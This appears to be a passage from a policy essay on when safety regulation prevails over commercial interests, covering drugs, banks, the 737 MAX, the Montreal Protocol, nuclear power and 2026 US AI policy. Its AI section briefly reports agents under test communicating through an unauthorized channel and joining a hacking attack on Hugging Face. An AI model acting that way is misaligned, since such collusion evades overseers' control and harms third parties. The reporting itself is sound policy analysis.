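The rule has still loosened. In the late 1980s people with AIDS protested that the FDA was keeping promising drugs from them, and in 1992 the agency began approving some drugs on early signs that they worked. Congress exempted dietary supplements from most of the requirements in 1994. Jonathan Darrow and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2020 that the share of new drugs supported by at least two major trials fell from 81% in 1995–97 to 53% in 2015–17. Patients wanted some of these changes as much as companies did, so the figures alone cannot show that commercial interests overrode safety.

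### Banks from 2008 to 2023

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months later. The act required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to undergo yearly stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. These banks also had to plan for their own bankruptcy and hold enough assets they could sell quickly.

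Congress began weakening the rules before regulators had finished writing them. In December 2014 it repealed a section that had restricted some of the riskier trading by federally insured banks, and attached the repeal to a budget bill. *The New York Times* had reported that recommendations from Citigroup made up more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier version of the repeal. In March 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee to raise the $50 billion threshold for stricter rules, arguing that banks like his posed no danger to the financial system. In May 2018 President Trump signed a law, supported by more than a dozen Senate Democrats, that raised the threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it lightened the rules for banks of that size.

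Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $70 billion in assets to more than $200 billion in two years. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic on 1 May.

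The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, estimated that under the old rules Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. Supervisors would have had to confront the problem three months before the run. The review also found that supervisors had spotted many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them. It blamed both the 2018 law and a change in supervisory policy. Randal Quarles, who had led the relaxation at the Federal Reserve, said the review gave no evidence for this. The older stress tests would probably have missed the danger anyway, since most of their scenarios assumed that interest rates would fall. On this evidence, the 2018 law made the failure more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

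Relaxing the rules for regional banks was only partly a case of commercial interests overriding safety. Congress had judged in 2010 that banks of this size needed stricter rules, and the main reason for relaxing them was the cost of compliance. But supporters had a reasonable argument that a regional bank was not another Lehman, and no crisis had yet contradicted them.

The 2023 bank failures led to a proposal to make large banks fund themselves with about 16% more shareholder money. Banks ran television advertisements against it, and in September 2024 the regulators offered to reduce the increase to 9%. They had not adopted the smaller increase when the administration changed in January 2025. The government had protected every depositor at the failed banks, so few voters had lost anything and most had little reason to follow the dispute.

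### The 737 MAX

Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) duty to promote air travel in 1996, a few months after a ValuJet airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people. But the agency still depended on manufacturers. It had too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, and had long appointed manufacturers' employees to do some of the work on its behalf. A 2005 rule let approved companies choose and manage these employees themselves. Boeing wanted the FAA to delegate still more, and on 5 October 2018 President Trump signed a law that made it harder for the agency to take back work it had delegated.

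On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. New software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had persuaded the FAA in 2016 to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know how powerful it had become.

That December, FAA analysts calculated that without a fix, MAX aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so. Officials knew of the risk and had the power to act, but the record does not show whether they held back to protect Boeing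 or because they believed the reminder was enough.

Congress passed a new certification law in December 2020, 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. The law restored the FAA's power to approve the individual Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf, and it required manufacturers to disclose more about software that controls an aircraft. It also barred the agency, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished two versions of the MAX by that deadline, and its chief executive had said in 2022 that the company might cancel one of them. In December 2022 Congress exempted both, on the condition that Boeing install two other safety improvements across the fleet. Boeing's supporters also made a safety argument for the exemption, saying that different cockpits in one family of aircraft could confuse pilots.

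In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and within three weeks stopped Boeing from increasing production. The FAA allowed an increase in October 2025, shortly after it gave Boeing back some authority to certify finished aircraft.

### What Washington did about AI in 2026

The year's main AI events produced several responses from the federal government, but hardly any of them bound a company.

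Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it revealed the danger of AI hacking to officials and the public at once, although no disaster had happened. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after the announcement in what Trump administration officials said and did, following months in which they had dismissed such risks. The June order on pre-release review was not binding. The Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's newest models was binding, but it applied to only one company, relied on a law written for foreign trade, and lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

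Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It would have put binding duties on frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million and, for three years, preempted state laws on how companies develop models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that the preemption made it harmful as written. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the preemption but praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk (Roll Call, 2026).

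Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, was attacked in July by AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were mostly treating the incident as "a giant oopsie". Ten days after the attack ended, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they drew from their June draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Like Kefauver, they already had a text when the public became interested, but their bill did not pass within twelve weeks as his did. By mid-October Congress had not passed any federal AI law and had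 left Washington until after the elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not specify a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies would therefore choose the people who check them, as Boeing did. The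 accord leaves room for stricter rules later, with a passage that reads "it may make sense to codify these steps", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The same day, Trump signed an executive order, binding only on the executive branch, that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The aim was to improve the technology's public image, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore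 due at the beginning of February 2027.

On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company would hire an outside auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same January date. Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which the September text did not allow. But a company that misses a date breaks no law, and the public may never see what the auditors find.

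### What the public wants

Most Americans wanted caution on AI before the events of 2026. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Later polls can show whether the events of 2026 changed opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question about feelings towards AI for years. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with mostly the same people before and after Anthropic announced Mythos. YouGov (2026) asked about regulation the week before the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll from September.

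| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Whether more AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | More concerned: 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | How much AI should be regulated | "Much more" 48%, "somewhat more" 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether government has done too little, too much or enough to regulate AI | Too little: 65% in February–March, 68% in June–July |
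| AP-NORC, September | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The three-point rise in Annenberg's poll could be chance, so Mythos does not seem to have changed many minds about regulation. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, too soon to measure the effect of the Hugging Face attack. The AP-NORC poll came after the attack, but without an earlier poll that asked the same thing, nobody can tell whether the attack changed opinion. About eight in ten people in that poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also rated economic growth as highly important, so they were not choosing between the two.

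Opinion about data centres did change over the same four months, with the share of Annenberg's respondents who opposed new ones in their area rising from 49% to 61%. In NBC's exit poll for November's elections, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering AI as well. The economy, fuel prices and corruption mattered more to voters, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were not the top issue.

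A data centre affects electricity bills and land near people's homes, and local voters can block it. Fewer people have seen harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. CBS News found that opposition to data centres is connected with a general distrust of AI, but a legislator who wins votes by opposing a data centre has not promised to support audits of frontier models. In the election, voters gave Congress a clearer instruction about data centres than about safety rules.

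### The bills before the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish how they manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. As introduced, it would also set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The News International reports that the government could stop developers from deploying dangerous models.

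Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that in November Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reporting, and add audits of research in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him, which would give her a stronger bill with less Republican support.

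The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of it in November. In March, before Mythos, Jacobs and Beyer had introduced a narrower bill that would make developers disclose how they train and test their models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). Any bill that has not become law by early January 2027 expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

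Two draft laws assign the burden of proof differently. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to take part in government testing before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As under the drug law, a developer that does nothing cannot sell. According to CNA, a draft Anthropic circulated in October would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop a model only if a disaster, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries or losses above $1 billion, was foreseeable and imminent. Under that draft, a model stays on sale if officials do nothing. If the history of drugs and banks is a guide, the Hawley and Blumenthal approach would be harder to pass and harder to erode.

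Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if everyone votes. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still disagree about preemption, but quotes an advocate of compulsory audits who says she is more optimistic than she was a year ago.

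If Congress took as long after the July attack as it did after Lehman's collapse or the second MAX crash, it would pass a law in the spring of 2028. Coffee's theory implies that public attention would have to last until then, and afterward while an agency wrote the details.

### Do near-misses move governments as deaths do?

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Governments have therefore had only near-misses to react to, and psychologists have found that people can learn the wrong lesson from those. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who heard that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were much more willing to take the risk. In later work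 with Matthew Cronin, they found that people take more care when they think of a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less when they think of it as one that the system withstood.

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and narrowly missed a hill. The airline warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. The government did not create a national system for pilots to report near-misses in confidence until after the crash.

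But near-misses have also led to binding rules. Thalidomide was largely a near-miss for Americans, and it changed their law because photographs of injured children in other countries showed them what Kelsey had prevented. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes at every plant. The FAA restricted Boeing within three weeks of the panel failure in 2024. These examples are too few to give a rate. In the nuclear and Boeing cases, a regulator could already give orders to the companies without a new law. In the thalidomide case, a finished bill was ready and the victims were visible.

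There were several draft bills on frontier AI in 2026, but no visible victims on that scale and no federal regulator with power over the models. California, which also had only near-misses, proposed much stricter rules than Washington, so the absence of deaths cannot fully explain the federal response. Trump's opposition to binding rules explains part of the difference. Waiting for deaths to change the politics would be a poor plan for supporters of a federal law if the first AI disaster were too large to recover from.

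## Cases where safety outweighed commerce

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best counterexample to the claim that commercial interests usually prevail over safety. In September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a commercially valuable family of chemicals, before scientists had proved that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer and before anyone could identify a single victim. The example is complicated, however, because DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, supported the agreement by then.

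### From the first warning to the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants around 1930, replacing gases that were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone, the gas that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules, because the reaction does not use it up. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts.

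The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a serious threat. Robert Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier.

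American consumers cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half before the government restricted CFCs, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1977 Congress gave EPA power over any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm first. In 1978 EPA banned CFCs in most spray cans. The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to pumps.

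Limiting CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder, and commerce prevailed there for several years. EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs in 1980, but the proposal stalled after DuPont helped organize a lobbying group against it and the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, took office. This was at most partly a case of commerce overriding safety, because the National Academy of Sciences had meanwhile lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped its research on substitutes. Manufacturers expected these to cost two to five times as much as CFCs (Dugoua, 2021, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*), and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

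Most European governments refused even to ban CFCs in spray cans. Industry warned that a ban would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and the British government was close to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban. That loss gave them a reason to want the same rules in Europe.

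In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, far faster than anyone had predicted. Although scientists did not attribute the loss to CFCs until March 1988, the discovery gave the public an image, a "hole" in the sky, that a gradual decline had not.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In September 1986 DuPont called for an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. The company still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but added that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth. It said that suitable substitutes had been known since 1980, but that neither customers nor regulators had given companies a reason to develop them. With the right incentives, it said, they could be on sale in about five years.

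DuPont had several reasons. That summer its own scientists had found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Its managers also expected strict American rules. EPA already had the power to make them, and an environmental group had sued the agency for not using it. The company could also profit from substitutes. The price of CFCs, after inflation, had not risen for a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them, but only if governments took CFCs off the market. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, since the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's price.

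Smith (1998) divides DuPont's strategy into two phases, in which it first led the industry's opposition and then, from 1986 to 1988, lobbied for a stronger treaty. But DuPont still resisted rapid cuts during the second phase. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while EPA wanted ten. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were to blame, the company announced that it would stop making them. An environmental lawyer called the conversion late but better than none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

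### The calculation in Washington

The Reagan administration was divided. EPA wanted deep cuts, and the White House budget office doubted that they were worthwhile. Sunstein reproduces EPA's estimates of what the United States would gain, in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
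| Benefit to the US | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the US | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone to cut CFC use would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost, but it would only have delayed the damage because other countries' use was growing. The benefits came largely from preventing skin cancer deaths, some as late as 2165, so their estimated value depended on a low discount rate. If saving a life is valued at $10 million, saving one a century from now is worth about $11,500 today at a discount rate of 7% a year and about $1.4 million at 2%.

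Sunstein argues that this kind of calculation largely determined the American position, and that a similar study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers ended the internal dispute. DeCanio (2003), who worked for the council at the time, agrees in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic arguments played a significant role. But Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, calls this a rewriting of history. In his account, a coalition of officials at EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere won despite White House resistance, with help from American manufacturers who wanted their European competitors to face the same rules.

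The treaty's opponents also damaged their own cause in May 1987, when newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to it, and he was ridiculed. The Senate voted 80 to 2 that year for strong action. Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, then overruled some of his own officials. The studies probably gave the treaty's supporters an argument that the budget office found hard to answer, but too many other factors favored the treaty to call the studies decisive.

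### How the treaty kept countries in

The United States had proposed cuts of 95% and the Europeans a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998, with ten extra years for developing countries. Members also had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. They threatened to restrict imports of goods that were made using CFCs but didn't contain them.

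These trade restrictions change the game in which two countries choose between strict and lax rules. In that game, a country got $11 billion by being lax while its neighbour was strict, and $10 billion by being strict too. If the neighbour's trade restrictions cost a lax country more than $1 billion, it does better to be strict. But if both countries are lax, neither restricts trade, and neither gains by becoming strict alone. So the restrictions work only once enough large countries have joined. For this reason, the protocol was to take effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

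In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop using CFCs completely by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries do the same. ICI, which had resisted controls, now saw a market for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone hole to close in the 2060s.

### Did the substitutes come first?

If companies already had substitutes, the Montreal Protocol was easy to agree to and is weak evidence that safety can outweigh commerce. Sunstein takes roughly this view of the American producers. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, claimed instead that the treaty had moved industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier.

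Dugoua tested the two accounts by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. She compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987, there were few patents on substitutes and no upward trend. Afterwards, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group, or by 135% and 180% using another statistical method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as the treaty made those inventions valuable, but they climbed gradually.

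Most of her list comes from a December 1988 report, so it favours chemicals that companies were taking seriously after the treaty, which may exaggerate the increase. The later version, Dugoua (2025), still concludes that the protocol increased innovation. Both accounts are partly right, because chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, learn to make them cheaply and redesign the equipment that used them. They did most of this after the treaty created a market.

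The timing suggests that the 1974 theory and the fear of skin cancer were enough to stop uses that were cheap to replace, such as spray cans, but not to control refrigerants. Those controls stalled until scientists discovered the ozone hole. The threat of American regulation best explains why DuPont acted in 1986, and expected profits explain why it asked for a treaty instead of merely accepting one. The trade restrictions probably mattered more for bringing in later members than for winning the first signatures. Falkner (2005) argues that companies help shape environmental rules because they direct the technology the rules depend on, and DuPont's case fits this argument well.

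### Closing the economy in 2020

The measures governments took against Covid-19 in March 2020 cost far more than protecting the ozone layer. Within weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, Italy, France, India, Britain and most American states had closed schools and many businesses and told people to stay at home. World output fell by about 3% that year, the worst fall since the 1930s, and Britain's fell by about 10%. The closures caused only part of the decline. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses in neighbouring places with different rules and found that customer visits had fallen by 60%, but that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall, because most people were staying at home out of fear. Still, officials ordered the closures knowing they would be expensive, then borrowed heavily to compensate workers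 and firms. Many American states began to reopen that spring before meeting the White House's criteria.

### Regulators who are too cautious

Safety concerns can also outweigh commercial interests when they shouldn't. Suppose a new drug has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 40% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it would save a net 400 lives on average (600 saved minus 200 killed). But a regulator who gets all the blame for the deaths and only a fifth of the credit for the lives saved will weigh 120 lives against 200 deaths and refuse. The people the drug would have saved never find out, so nobody complains. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug. He said hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

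In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman estimated the effect of the 1962 law requiring proof that new drugs were effective. He used data from before the law to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then predicted how many would have appeared without it. The number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and based on his model he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless ones. He concluded that patients had lost far more from drugs they never got than they had saved by not buying ineffective ones.

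Critics pointed out that the decline began before 1962. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain to account for declines in other countries. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, regulation cut it by about half. Britain had also tightened its rules after thalidomide, though less strictly, so the comparison may understate the effect.

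The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to weigh the benefits and harms of keeping a drug off the market. While the FDA had not allowed its sale, William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared drug availability in the United States and Britain, estimated that it could save thousands of American lives a year. British doctors, who were already using it, then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes, and the maker withdrew it from general use.

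Better evidence of excessive caution comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. However, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later. By these estimates, the FDA of the 1980s was too slow. It moved faster when the people harmed by delay were visible and organized, as AIDS patients were.

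### The rising cost of nuclear plants

A nuclear regulator is in a similar position, since people blame it for an accident but not for the smoke from a coal plant that a utility built instead. According to the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, a critic of nuclear power, the inflation-adjusted cost of new American reactors per unit of capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978. He attributed most of the increase to regulators, who demanded safer designs as the number of reactors grew. After Three Mile Island, the regulator ordered further changes to half-finished plants. Delay itself was expensive, because a utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 12% interest paid another $240 million for each year its plant stood idle.

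Regulation was only one cause of the rise in cost. In a 2020 study of American nuclear plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Poor productivity on building sites also contributed. Regulation still accounted for some of the indirect expenses, because engineers spent part of their time redesigning plants to satisfy regulators. Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared countries in 2016 and found that costs rose much less outside the United States. They fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. But some of the Korean savings are suspect, because investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

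Local politics could stop a nuclear plant. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost more than $5 billion, compared with an early estimate of under $100 million. It never sold power commercially, largely because local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

Too much caution about nuclear power probably led to more deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, which suggests that building more plants would have prevented more. Nobody knows how many plants went unbuilt because of safety rules alone, since demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. This moves the commission slightly back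 towards the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1975.

### The case that AI rules will be too strict

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thinks AI regulation will repeat these mistakes. He told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that European regulation had "devastated" the European digital economy and that paperwork burdens small firms most. In other testimony, he asked whether AI would be "born free", as he thinks the internet was in the 1990s, or born in a regulatory cage. He wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on excessive AI regulation while officials learn more. The disappearance of apps after Europe's privacy law gives his view some support. But Europe also has less venture capital than America and a market split among many languages, so regulation does not fully explain its smaller technology industry.

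The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a more tactical argument after the November elections. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto could lead Congress to pass a light law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londono fears that a government that tightens its rules for today's models will probably impose harsher ones as more powerful models arrive. In the Washington Examiner, he warned that rigid rules could "smother a fast-moving technology before its benefits are fully understood".

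Dean Ball, who later worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump White House, accepts much more of the case for safety. He thinks society should build its safeguards around the most advanced models first, because nobody fully understands them and their capabilities soon become cheap enough for almost anyone to use. He doubts that a central regulator could keep up, because developers change their models almost weekly and some rules based on computing power missed models that gained abilities through later training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, which provides for independent bodies to check models,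 resembles part of this plan.

A serious objection to Ball's plan is that developers could pick the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 crash, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball's plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and government would oversee them. But the plan works only if officials are willing to discipline a lenient certifier that the industry likes, so they would face commercial pressure too.

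Others object to leaving a regulatory gap while the federal government decides what to do. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, a group of state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, oppose federal limits on state laws. They acknowledge AI's promise but point to dangers such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal rules. The Center for American Progress, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, describes it as a route to much broader deregulation. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, share Thierer's preference for national policy over state laws but want Congress to act decisively now.

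The comparison with drugs also fits AI poorly at present. The FDA leaned towards caution because a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, while an American AI model goes on sale unless somebody stops it. The bias that Peltzman studied would be a danger mainly if Congress required approval before release. Some politicians want to go further. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Thierer and Londono are therefore arguing against real proposals, but not against any current law.

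### What these cases have in common

People feared the harm in all these cases, even when few had suffered it. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that the public judges risks less by the number of deaths than by *dread*, the sense that a danger is uncontrollable and catastrophic, and that nuclear power is among the most dreaded risks. Skin cancer and a hole in the ozone layer were easy to picture, and photographs showed the harm thalidomide had done. Dread helps safety prevail over commerce whether or not it should, which is partly why governments have regulated nuclear power more strictly than coal, although coal has killed far more people.

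Affordable alternatives also helped safety prevail. Manufacturers could replace CFCs at a tolerable price, utilities could burn coal instead of uranium, and doctors could keep prescribing older drugs. The pandemic is the partial exception. Office staff could work from home, but governments had to pay workers who could not, such as waiters.

The affected industry was often divided. DuPont gained from the Montreal Protocol, large refiners gained from limits on lead in gasoline, and big drug companies could afford trials that small ones could not. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between campaigners and companies that stand to gain coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Governments imposed the pandemic closures of 2020 even though no industry wanted them, so safety can outweigh commerce without such a split.

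The most consistent condition across these cases is that a public body already had the power to act, so it did not have to wait for legislation that industry could block. The EPA could regulate CFCs before DuPont changed its mind, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold approval, and many health authorities could close businesses under existing emergency powers.

Climate change, Sunstein's other case, is a useful comparison because it involved the same country and a similar kind of pollution. The damage seemed distant, and replacing fossil fuels looked very expensive. Most of American industry opposed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified the treaty, which President George W. Bush opposed on the grounds that it would seriously harm the economy. The EPA also had no clear authority over carbon dioxide until a Supreme Court decision in 2007.

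The authority to say no does not guarantee good decisions. It let regulators resist the makers of CFCs and keep thalidomide off the American market, but it also let them delay useful drugs and nuclear reactors.

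## Whether history shows a general tendency

Leaded petrol stayed on sale in America for decades after doctors warned about it, but the FDA refused to let Merrell sell thalidomide there in the early 1960s. Counting such cases cannot show which outcome is more common, because historians do not pick their cases at random. Disasters lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, but few people write about a hazard that officials controlled before it did much harm.

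### How a list of disasters can mislead

Suppose officials consider one safety measure for each of 1,000 hazards and override 300 of the measures. A famous disaster follows 20% of the overrides but only 1% of the adopted measures, which makes 60 and 7 disasters respectively. A historian who studies all 67 disasters will find that officials had overridden safety before about 90% of them, although they did so for only 30% of the hazards.

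The historian's figure stays high even if the number of overrides is very different:

| Measures overridden, out of 1,000 | Disasters after an override | Other disasters | Share of disasters that followed an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 9 | 69% |
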